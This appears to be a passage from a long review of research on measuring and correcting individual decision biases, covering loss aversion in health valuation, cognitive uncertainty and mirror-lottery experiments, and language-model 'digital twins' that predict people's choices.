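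Correcting for bias can bring two methods to nearly the same value, but that value may be wrong. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period of illness. They measured the biases of 97 students directly in choices about years of life, without assuming any particular curve. For a state with slight problems in walking and usual activities, the average value was 0.75 by the standard gamble and 0.67 by the time trade-off. After correction, the values were 0.51 and 0.49. A value of 0.49 means that ten years with these slight problems are worth less than five healthy years, which is hard to believe. The official Dutch value is 0.88, so the correction moved both results further from it. Lipman and colleagues think their young, healthy sample partly explains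 why even the uncorrected values were so low.

When the researchers instead fitted Tversky and Kahneman's curve to each student's answers, the standard gamble still gave 0.60 and the time trade-off 0.50. Agreement between the two methods therefore depended on the shape of the correction as well as on measuring the biases in the right domain.

### Loss aversion for years of life

To measure λ for health, Lipman and colleagues asked people to imagine a fixed remaining lifespan and then offered them gambles that could lengthen or shorten it. Suppose someone finds an even chance of gaining five years or losing three as good as no change. They also find a 50% chance of gaining five years as good as a certain gain of two, and a 50% chance of losing three years as bad as a certain loss of one. Since the possible gain and loss in the first gamble balance, the certain gain and loss must balance too.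 Losing one year therefore hurts as much as gaining two years pleases, so λ is 2.

The median among the students was also 2. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public and found medians of 2 and 1.88, depending on whether people imagined having ten or twenty years left. Both are close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 and to the average of 1.955 in the meta-analysis of loss aversion. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, also varied the quality of life in the years at stake and found no systematic effect on loss aversion.

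So the typical size of loss aversion seems to be similar for money and health, but probability weighting differs. The students' median γ for health was 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, compared with 0.61 and 0.69 for money. If the woman with back pain had these median health parameters, her corrected value would be 0.77 instead of 0.65. Most of that difference comes from the probability weights, since changing only λ from 2.25 to 2 would raise the value to 0.68. The curve-free measurements found stronger weighting than these medians suggest, so 0.77 may be too high. Still, a system that reused the whole planner from money gambles because λ was similar could make a large error.

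The correction also depends on whose loss aversion for money the system borrows. In laboratory and student samples, 70–90% of people are usually loss averse, compared with about half in the American surveys by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues. If the typical person's λ for money is close to 1, the borrowed correction should give 0.81. But 82% of the Dutch respondents were loss averse about years of life when they imagined having ten left, and 73% when they imagined having twenty. A correction based on the American surveys might therefore be too small for health. This comparison is rough, because the Americans chose between gambles for real money and the Dutch between imaginary lifespans.

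The stakes are also far higher in health, which would be a problem if λ changed with stake size. Several papers claim that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that these papers may confuse loss aversion with probability weighting and with people's declining sensitivity to larger amounts. If Bleichrodt and L’Haridon are right, λ could carry over from small gambles to life-and-death choices, provided researchers measure it separately from the other two.

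### The same person in different decisions

A health service needs only the average value of a health state, so it can tolerate large differences between people. Suppose half of a population has a λ of 1 and the other half has a λ of 3.5. If everyone gave the same answer of 0.90, the average corrected value would be 0.68, and using the average λ of 2.25 for everyone would give 0.65. For an individual, the error would be much larger. The middle half of the Dutch respondents had a λ between 1.29 and 3.42. With the money weights, that range would give corrected values from 0.76 to 0.55. Some of this spread is noise, but an assistant would need to know how much, and where its own user falls.

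Individual loss aversion carries over to some extent from one kind of choice about money to another. In one comparison, customers of a car manufacturer stated prices for buying and selling an item, and decided whether to take coin flips that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Those whose selling prices were high relative to their buying prices tended to refuse more flips, and the correlation was strong. About 82% were loss averse by their prices and 71% by the flips. Average loss aversion was higher when measured by prices, so using one measure in place of the other would preserve much of the ranking of individuals but misstate how loss averse they are.

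This result is hard to reconcile with *Econographics*, in which the prices people would pay for a lottery ticket were almost unrelated to the prices at which they would sell it. If the two prices reflect separate attitudes, the gap between them may not measure a single bias that a system could use elsewhere. The two studies used different goods and different samples, which may partly explain the conflict.

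Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found some evidence that people's attitudes to gains and losses are a lasting individual trait. These attitudes were about as stable over time as risk aversion and predicted behaviour outside the survey better than risk aversion did. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered financial shocks, and they tended to hold more of their assets in stocks. But all of these outcomes concern money, so we can infer little from them about how the same people would value years of life.

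Individuals were not very consistent even within health. When the Dutch interviewers changed the imagined lifespan from ten years to twenty, 75% of people stayed in the same category (loss averse, loss neutral or gain seeking), compared with the 60% expected by chance. In *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025) asked 100 British adults to make the same kinds of choice for themselves and for a 10-year-old child, and a slight majority were more loss averse for the child. Correcting each set of answers with the matching λ widened the gap between the adult and child values and made the values more variable.

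### What counts as a loss

The formula also assumes that people treat the certain health state as their reference point. If the woman with back pain instead compares everything with death, both the back pain and the cure are gains. λ then drops out, and her value is w⁺(0.90), or 0.71. If she compares everything with full health, both back pain and death are losses. λ multiplies both sides and cancels, leaving a value of 1 − w⁻(0.10), or 0.83. The same answer and the same biases give 0.65, 0.71 or 0.83, depending on which reference point she used.

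Lipman and colleagues cite evidence that people usually take whatever stays constant in the question as their reference point, which supports the formula, but also evidence that some people use full health. A system could therefore know someone's λ exactly and still apply it where it has no effect on the choice.

The assumed reference point matters most for severe illness. Lipman and colleagues tried two plausible reference points for states that people consider worse than death. The worst state in their study had an average value of −0.68 before correction. After correction, the average was −0.94 with one reference point and −3.41 with the other.

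### Is the correction paternalistic?

The woman told the interviewer she would accept at most a 10% chance of death to cure her back pain. The correction treats her as if she had said 35%. One objection is that this is paternalistic, because it replaces her judgement with an economist's theory of how she ought to choose.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker reply that the method of measurement is at fault. Sugden (2022) quotes them in *Debiasing or regularisation?* as writing that biases are "not to be interpreted as irrationalities on the client's part". They prefer to show people their inconsistent answers and let them reconsider, and they offer the formula as a "quick and dirty" substitute when that is impractical.

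Sugden thinks the reply works best for public budgets. A health service has to divide its money between patients, and consulting citizens about what they value is the opposite of paternalism. If their answers conflict, officials need a consistent way to summarise them, and can choose expected utility without accusing anyone of a mistake. He calls this regularisation, and distinguishes it from debiasing, which is meant to uncover a person's true preferences. He doubts that such preferences always exist. Someone whose choice between two options changes with the description may have no firm preference between them, and expected utility theory provides no way to tell which answer is the error.

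This defence does not extend easily to an assistant that acts for one person. Suppose a surgeon offers the woman an operation with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. She has said that she would refuse any risk above 10%. But the operation has an expected utility of 0.85, above her corrected value of 0.65, so an assistant using the formula would recommend it. It would override a choice she had already described, based on other people's choices about money.

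The Dutch interviews included something like the reconsideration that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker preferred. Lipman and colleagues showed respondents the values that their time trade-off answers implied and let them change the numbers. Depending on the health state, 38% to 69% kept the value, and those who changed it lowered it more often than they raised it, as the correction predicts. For one moderate state, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.76, whereas the correction lowered it to 0.70 or 0.67. This suggests that the correction goes in the right direction but too far. However, people may have stayed close to the number on the screen, and adjusting a number did not require them to give up any years of life.

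### Use by health agencies

Health agencies generally do not apply these corrections. Guidance in Britain and the Netherlands recommends EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health in five dimensions. Its standard valuation method uses the time trade-off. If someone considers eight years in full health as good as ten years with an illness, the illness gets a value of 0.8. With no discounting, correcting for a λ of 2 would lower that value to 8 / (8 + 2 × 2), or 0.67. Hoogenboom and Lipman report that nearly all applications use the uncorrected calculation, and they find it unclear whether values for the children's version of the questionnaire should be corrected.

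Researchers could measure the biases on health questions instead of borrowing them from money gambles, but this would lengthen the interviews and add measurement error. Discounting also varied so much among the Dutch respondents that Lipman and colleagues doubt one average curve could correct everyone's answers. They consider it an open question whether health values should account for loss aversion, and how.

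## Whether difficulty explains errors better than fixed biases

The students who gambled with imaginary years of life distorted probabilities less than people usually do with money. If probability weighting is a fixed bias, it failed to transfer. But people may distort probabilities because they find decisions hard, in which case the size of the error would vary with the difficulty of the task while the process behind it stayed the same. This is the strongest reason to expect a general process behind inconsistent biases. A system could learn that process once and use it to work out the bias in each new task.

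### Answers pulled towards a default

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model this process simply. A person who cannot work out the best answer exactly starts from a default, the answer they would give without thinking, and moves only part of the way towards the best one. On average,

answer = s × best answer + (1 − s) × default

Here s lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the person finds the problem harder.

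Suppose a woman cares only about average payoffs, has an s of 0.6, and by default values any gamble at 40% of its prize. A 10% chance of $20 has an average payoff of $2, but she values it at $4.40. A 90% chance of $20 has an average payoff of $18, but she values it at $14. She looks risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second, which is the pattern that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting. If a clearer description raised her s to 0.9, she would value the gambles at $2.60 and $17, and most of the apparent bias would disappear.

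Nobody can observe s directly, but people often know when they are unsure. Enke and Graeber call this cognitive uncertainty and measure it by asking people how likely their best answer is to lie close to the one they gave. In their main experiments, 500 people valued lotteries and another 500 judged which of two bags some coloured balls had come from. Everyone also estimated the chance that an investment in American shares would fall below a given value in a year. In the table, sensitivity is how far the average answer moved when the probability of winning a lottery, or the correct probability for the bags, rose by one point.

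| | Lotteries | Bags of balls |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with some uncertainty | 83% | 93% |
| Sensitivity at no uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity at 50% uncertainty | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Estimated default | 43% | 52% |
| Correlation with uncertainty on the same problem, repeated | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with uncertainty about shares | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Uncertain people also responded less to the odds when they forecast share prices. Difficulty seems to cause the distortion. When the experimenters replaced the stated probabilities with arithmetic problems, uncertainty rose by nearly half and answers moved further towards the middle. A fixed probability-weighting parameter cannot explain this shift, because the odds had not changed.

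The evidence that a person's uncertainty carries over from one task to another is much weaker. People who were unsure about lotteries were only slightly more likely to be unsure about shares. If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would raise the correlation with uncertainty about shares only to 0.27 for lotteries and 0.50 for bags, and the bags and shares tasks both ask for a probability. Nobody did both the lotteries and the bags, so the experiments don't measure how uncertainty in those two tasks is related. The process may well be general, but a system could not measure someone's s on lotteries and assume the same value elsewhere.

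Enke and Graeber also have no general theory of what sets the default or what makes a problem hard. Their model fits best when people read the odds. When people learn the odds by experience, they often give rare events too little weight, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

### Lottery errors without a lottery

If difficulty causes these errors, people should still make them when there is no risk. Oprea tested this by showing people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 90 boxes held $25 and ten held nothing. In the lottery version, people would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The two versions call for similar arithmetic, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

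The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and they did the reverse when the boxes held losses. On average, this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. The size of a person's errors in mirrors correlated at 0.62 with the size of their errors in lotteries. Only 14% of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

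The critics who traced the match to people with comprehension errors make two main arguments, which one of them explains on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. The first is that many participants were confused. About 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among the quarter of participants who made no comprehension errors, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

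The second argument is that careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 average $12.50, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. Careless people will make this error in both lotteries and mirrors, so their errors will correlate. A direct choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 avoids the problem, because someone who answers at random takes each option half the time. George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment with direct choices. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors.

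In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the median hides most of the errors. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people in ten value a mirror exactly and three of the other four make the same kind of error, the median error is zero but the average is not.

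Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. People had to correct each mistake before going on, and the error rate fell by more than half between the first and last mirror questions. Those who made more mistakes in training also showed stronger prospect-theory patterns in lotteries, which would not happen if their only problem was mistaking mirrors for lotteries. In a follow-up post, Data Colada attributes the remaining errors to leftover confusion and random answers.

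Oprea's reply makes it unlikely that people mistook one task for the other, but it does not rule out carelessness. Enke and Graeber's formula does not rule it out either, since it also describes someone who thinks hard on some questions and answers the rest at random. The difference matters for transfer because a careless person's default is the middle of whatever scale the experimenter provides, and a decision about how much to save comes with no such scale. The experiments by Bernheim and colleagues also suggest that much of people's caution with lotteries is a real attitude to risk. Difficulty probably explains part of the prospect-theory pattern, but these experiments do not establish how much.

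### Delay and other decisions

Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, apply the same idea to waiting. People who are unsure treat different delays as more alike than they are, which can make an exponential discounter look hyperbolic. Suppose a man's true discount rate is 1% a month, so that $100 is worth $99 to him in one month and about $55 in five years. If his s is 0.6 and his default is to value any delayed payment at half its amount, he will value the two payments at about $79 and $53. The payment seems to lose $21 of its value to him in the first month and only $26 over the next 59, even though he has no bias toward the present.

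Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, summarise four findings from their later work that led them to call hyperbolic discounting of money a mistake:

- people who were more uncertain discounted more hyperbolically;
- so did people whose answers varied more when they saw the same choices again;
- making the choices more complex strengthened the pattern;
- people who discounted more hyperbolically also showed more of the same pattern in mirror tasks that involved no delay.

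An assistant that treated this pattern as present bias would offer the man ways to bind himself to his plans, when he needs help with the arithmetic. In the 2021 paper on delay, people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. But difficulty does not obviously explain why people put off more work when the day arrives. The choice is no harder on Saturday than on Wednesday, so the pull towards a default should be about the same on both days. Present bias over effort may therefore be a different error, which a system would have to measure separately.

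Researchers now call the wider pattern behavioural attenuation, meaning that people respond too weakly to facts that should change their decisions, especially when they are unsure. Besides the tasks above, Enke and Graeber found it in forecasts of inflation, estimates of the income distribution, and bets with unknown odds. This range is much wider than that of any single bias in the test batteries. But attenuation describes how far people's answers move in response to the facts, and a system would still need to know where those answers start.

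Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues found that people who avoided small gambles reported less uncertainty than others. When the researchers asked people why they were unsure, the most common reason was not knowing what they would win. These people may have misunderstood the question and reported the lottery's risk rather than doubt about their choice. Enke and Graeber asked 206 people the same question and a follow-up. When people gave this as their main reason, 74% of the follow-up answers were that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which option was best.

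This largely answers the worry about misunderstanding. But Enke and Graeber accept that confidence is often misplaced, and that in some tasks confident people tend to be wrong and doubtful ones right. A system that corrected only hesitant choices would leave those confident mistakes uncorrected.

### Why mistakes can look like a taste for risk

People with higher cognitive ability should make fewer errors, but they need not have different attitudes to risk. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Individual studies had found links in both directions, and the meta-analysis attributes those links to differences in how the tasks score random answers.

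Suppose a task offers ten choices between a gamble and a sure sum, and the gamble is worth more on average in only three. Someone who cares only about the average takes the gamble three times. Someone who answers at random takes it about five times and appears to enjoy risk. If the gamble were worth more in seven of the ten choices, the same random answers would look cautious. Most tasks resemble the first version, so errors usually make people look more willing to take risks than they are.

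Errors can also be associated with greater caution. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with dice. Students who recorded their practice results wrongly were more likely to become cautious with the more complicated lists of lotteries, but not with simpler tasks. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that the direction of an error depends on the task.

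A system might therefore carry a person's error rate from one task to the next and use each new task's layout to work out which way the errors will push the choice. It should not use reported uncertainty in place of that rate. In Enke and Graeber's experiments, uncertainty was largely unrelated to scores on a reasoning test, so the people who make the most errors may not be those who feel least sure.

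### A general rule with learned weights

In machine learning, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* applies a similar idea to attention. It models a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. To overtake, the driver needs to notice the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but not one parked at the roadside. The driver should include an object if the improvement to the plan outweighs the effort of noticing it. Experience also creates habits of attention, so someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may tend to overlook it.

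The model makes some pictures of the road more likely than others:

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + h × ice(C))

C is the set of objects in the picture, V(C) is how well the driver would actually do by planning with that picture, n(C) is the number of objects in it, and ice(C) is the number of ice patches. The driver's habit is h, which is negative for someone who tends to overlook ice. The driver will probably notice a single patch if the gain from noticing it, minus 1, plus h, is above zero.

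Suppose noticing a patch of ice is worth 5 points on an open stretch and 60 beside parked cars. A driver with an h of −10 overlooks the first patch and notices the second, while a driver with an h of −100 overlooks both. The first driver makes a mistake only on the open stretch, even though the habit is the same in both places. An observer who knew the rule and the habit could predict both results, but one who had recorded only a tendency to ignore ice would be wrong about the second patch.

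The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid, with different habits for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover those habits from 125 drives per driver. They recovered the habits for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars poorly. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car, so almost any driver would watch for one, and habit made little difference to what they did. A habit can therefore be hard to detect when the stakes are high, even if it would matter when less is at risk.

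They also tried a standard method that assumes drivers see everything and explains their behaviour by a hidden reward for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting version drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In a more realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the attention model recovered three other habits from the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving.

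The researchers estimated habits only for simulated drivers, all of whom used the planning rule that the method assumed. They also gave the method the drivers' goals. So they have shown how a system might learn habits of attention when it is given the goal, but not that it could use those habits to discover an unknown goal. At the start of each drive, their model also fixes what the driver will notice, so it cannot represent someone who spots the ice halfway through.

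### What a system would have to observe

To transfer a process, a system needs to know how it applies to the new decision. Suppose a woman puts 45% of her savings into shares. If her s is 0.5 and her default is an even split, the formula implies that her best share is 40%. If her default is 30% instead, her best share is 60%. If she found the decision easy, with an s of 0.9, and her default is an even split, her best share is about 44%. The system can't tell from her choice alone which of these is right, and it couldn't learn her default for savings from her answers to lottery questions.

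The system could estimate the difficulty by asking how sure she is, or by checking whether she chooses differently when the same question comes up again. These measures correlate at only about 0.3, so it would be better to use both. The system could also use features of the problem itself. Across 948 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, Enke and Graeber found that people contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's prizes were more spread out (a correlation of 0.53).

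To find the woman's default, the system has to change how hard the question is. If she moves to 42% when it explains the funds more clearly, and to 48% when it makes the description more complicated, her default is probably above 45% and her best share below it. The same test can help distinguish difficulty from indifference. An investor who hardly reacts when a fund's fees double may be unable to work out what they will cost her, or she may not care. If she still hardly reacts after seeing the cost in dollars, indifference becomes more likely. To apply the attention model, the system would also have to find out whether she had noticed the fees at all.

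## Language models that predict one person's choices on new tasks

Most of the evidence so far compares two measures at a time, such as loss aversion in gambles and loss aversion about years of life. But even if each relationship is weak, a system that combined hundreds of a person's answers could predict that person's choices well. Researchers have tested this by giving a language model one person's answers to a long survey and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. The method doesn't require a theory of which biases carry over from one domain to another, because the model can use any pattern it finds.

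### Five hundred answers per person

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the main public dataset for building twins. Over three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, including loss aversion and present bias. The researchers held out 88 of these questions, from 17 tasks. Sixteen tasks were experiments on biases such as framing, anchoring and sunk costs, and the other asked whether people would buy each of 40 products at a given price. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each person's other answers and predicted the held-out ones. In a fourth session, the participants answered the held-out questions again.

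For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is the share of predictions that match. For a numerical question, it is

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of possible answers

The twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own earlier answers and 59.2% for random guessing. Toubia and colleagues divide 71.7 by 81.7 and report that the twins reach 88% of people's own consistency. But random guessing reaches 72% by the same calculation. The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway from that of random guessing to that of people's own earlier answers.

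The twins predicted people's choices badly on several tasks where people often err. In one, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. In another, participants guessed a series of uncertain outcomes, and the best strategy was to pick the more likely outcome every time. Every twin chose this strategy, but only about 30% of people did.

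### High accuracy with no correlation

Accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer. Correlation across individuals measures whether people with higher predictions also give higher answers. In this made-up example, four people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to buy an extended warranty, and two models predict their ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
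|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | | |
| Model A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 90% | 0 |
| Model B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 70% | 1 |

Model A is accurate because its predictions and everyone's ratings are all near the middle, but it gives no information about who is keener on warranties. Model B's predictions are 3 points too high for everyone but put people in the right order. A researcher with a few real ratings could correct model B by subtracting 3, but no such correction would make model A's predictions distinguish Ana from Dev.

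Correlations calculated across questions for a single person are much higher, because someone who likes popular things and dislikes unpopular ones will match almost any sensible prediction. An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported its correlations this way.

### Nineteen new studies

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news story or accept an algorithm's hiring decisions. The researchers, who included several of the dataset's creators, used the larger GPT-4.1 and varied how much information they gave it about each person.

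| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly 90% of the twins' improvement in accuracy over random answers came from the model's predictions about people in general. Giving the model the full survey instead of demographics improved accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It raised the correlation more clearly, to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Part of that correlation also comes from the study's design. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version, so the model reached a correlation of 0.080 even with no personal information.

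The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

Most of these outcomes were attitudes and preferences, and only ten tested rationality. The tests of default effects, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option, suggest where the twins' biases come from. People showed the effect in a new scenario about green energy but not in a classic one about organ donation, whereas the twins showed it strongly for organ donation and not at all for green energy. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the published finding. A system that learned about errors this way would predict the textbook bias even for a user who did not have it.

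### Predicting who gives the biased answer

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to the original bias experiments in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* To remove the effect of seeing different versions, they compared each person only with others who saw the same version, and did the same for the twins. Across 12 comparisons, the median correlation between twin and person was 0.028. The table shows six of these comparisons. Effects are differences in answers between the two versions, measured in standard deviations, and the sign shows which version drew higher answers.

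| Task | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Sunk costs | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Base rates | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.03 |
| Favouring one's own side | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Judging by proportions | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

The framing result is a real example of model A. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but barely predicted which people would give higher answers. By contrast, the last row has the highest correlation, but its average effect is in the wrong direction.

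Noise in people's answers must lower these correlations. Toubia and colleagues report retest accuracy rather than a retest correlation, so the exact ceiling is unknown. In Stango and Zinman's panel, people's scores on a bias correlated at 0.33 on average with their own scores three years earlier. At that reliability, a perfect prediction of the lasting part of each answer would correlate at √0.33, or 0.57, with the answers, so noise of that size cannot explain a median correlation of 0.028.

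The experiments also showed each participant only one version of each problem, so they did not measure any individual's framing effect. Someone may prefer the risky option under either description, and a correlation of answers mixes that preference with the framing bias. A model that cannot predict who will give a high answer on one version is unlikely to predict whose answer would change most between versions, but the experiments cannot test that directly.

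### Centaur and people in general

Results from Centaur, a model that predicts behaviour in psychology experiments, seem much more favourable. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training (fine-tuning) Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains over 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Centaur takes the instructions and a participant's choices so far as input and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

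Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. In one, participants looked for treasure by choosing between magic carpets, whereas the training data had the same task with spaceships. Another had three slot machines, although the training data included only games with two machines or more than three. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

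They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, L. The table shows exp(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

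The specialised models are formulas, such as prospect theory, that psychologists use for each kind of task. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments compared, so some patterns in human choice carry over to new tasks. But these are patterns in how people in general behave. If 70% of people pick the safer option in a new task, a model can give everyone a 70% chance of picking it and predict the group's overall behaviour correctly without distinguishing between any two members.

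Centaur uses information about the individual, since it reads their earlier choices, but those choices come from the same experiment. None of the tests gave it someone's choices between lotteries and had it predict how that person would reason about logic problems. Its success at predicting a new task therefore does not show that one person's errors carried over to that task. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it performed worse than GPT-4.1. They note that its underlying model was weaker and that Binz and colleagues had not trained it to use descriptions of people.

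Critics also dispute what Centaur learned. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it had done best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when the input contained only the sequence of keys pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer. Centaur did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the information there. But a model can predict that someone will press the same key again without representing what they want or what mistake they are making.

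Researchers also disagree about how closely Centaur matches people when it generates a whole series of choices itself. Binz and colleagues tested this because it is harder than predicting one choice at a time. They found that in a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur's choices in the same game differed substantially from people's because it did not respond as they do to the number of turns left. In another task, Centaur sometimes failed to switch after the better option changed. The disagreement may arise partly because matching people's average earnings is a weaker test than matching how they adapt.

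### Whether better models close the gap

Peng and colleagues also tried two stronger general-purpose models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

Wang and colleagues compared how well older and newer models predict the way Democrats and Republicans see each other. This subject should favour twins, because the models received each person's party membership, which is directly relevant to the answers. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average correlation with individuals rose from 0.190 to 0.222, while the error in the group-level results fell by almost half. Between two versions of the Chinese model Qwen, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187, even though the group-level results improved. Better group-level predictions therefore did not reliably bring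 similar improvements in predicting individuals. More capable models than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are now available and could do better.

One reason to doubt that the twins will do much better is that a quite different method also performed poorly. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees, on the same survey answers. Unlike the twins, it was also trained on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A larger training sample might raise that figure, but this result suggests that 500 answers hold limited information about how the same person will answer questions on a new subject.

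People's inconsistency also doesn't fully explain the models' errors. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions of whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products. The participants gave the same answer in two sessions 85% of the time, but GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, matched only 57% of their answers in one session and 56% in the other when given the full survey. Three other models, including the full GPT-5.4, did not reliably improve on GPT-5.4-nano in both sessions.

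Giving the small model less to read did help. Deng and colleagues had a language model search for relevant traits in data on other participants and products, and it identified restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. The small model then received only the seven survey answers about these traits and a rule for applying them, and its accuracy rose to 62% and 63%. Models had evidently been using their information poorly. But a gap of more than 20 points remained, perhaps because much of the consistency in people's choices comes from liking a particular juice or brand, which no personality test records.

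*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) similarly found that a language model could predict an individual finance chief's survey answers when it had that person's answers from earlier rounds, but predicted first-time respondents' answers only weakly. Answering a recurring survey is much closer to a retest than to a new task.

The limit on prediction therefore seems to come largely from people themselves. They answer a repeated question fairly consistently, so randomness is not the main cause, but their answers to other questions do little to predict that answer. The weak correlations between individual biases show the same pattern, and a better language model cannot overcome it without better information about the person.

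### Separating the error from the choice

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, came close to testing whether a description of someone's planner helps predict their answers. For each of 100 people, a language model wrote a three-part profile covering their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. The part on decisions included their mistakes on reasoning tests and their likely biases. Two small models then used different combinations of the parts to predict the held-out answers from *Twin-2K-500*.

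Adding the values to the other two parts raised accuracy on purchases by 3.4 percentage points with one model and 2.6 with the other. Adding the description of how people decide helped much less. When added to background alone, it raised accuracy on the bias tasks by 0.6 points with one model and did not help the other. When the profile already included values, the description made no significant difference with either model. Adding the values lowered accuracy on the sunk-cost task by 7 and 11 points.

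This is weak evidence that goals carry over to a new task more easily than errors do. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy, not correlation, so their results do not show how well the profiles distinguished one person from another. They also told the model that wrote the profiles that it could not reliably predict framing, anchoring or sunk-cost effects, which may have made its descriptions of those biases vague.

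The profiles also show how hard it is to sort a person's answers into errors and goals. The part on how people decide included answers about waiting for money as evidence about their reasoning, and the part on what they value also included time preferences. The model therefore treated impatience as a flaw in one part and a taste in the other.

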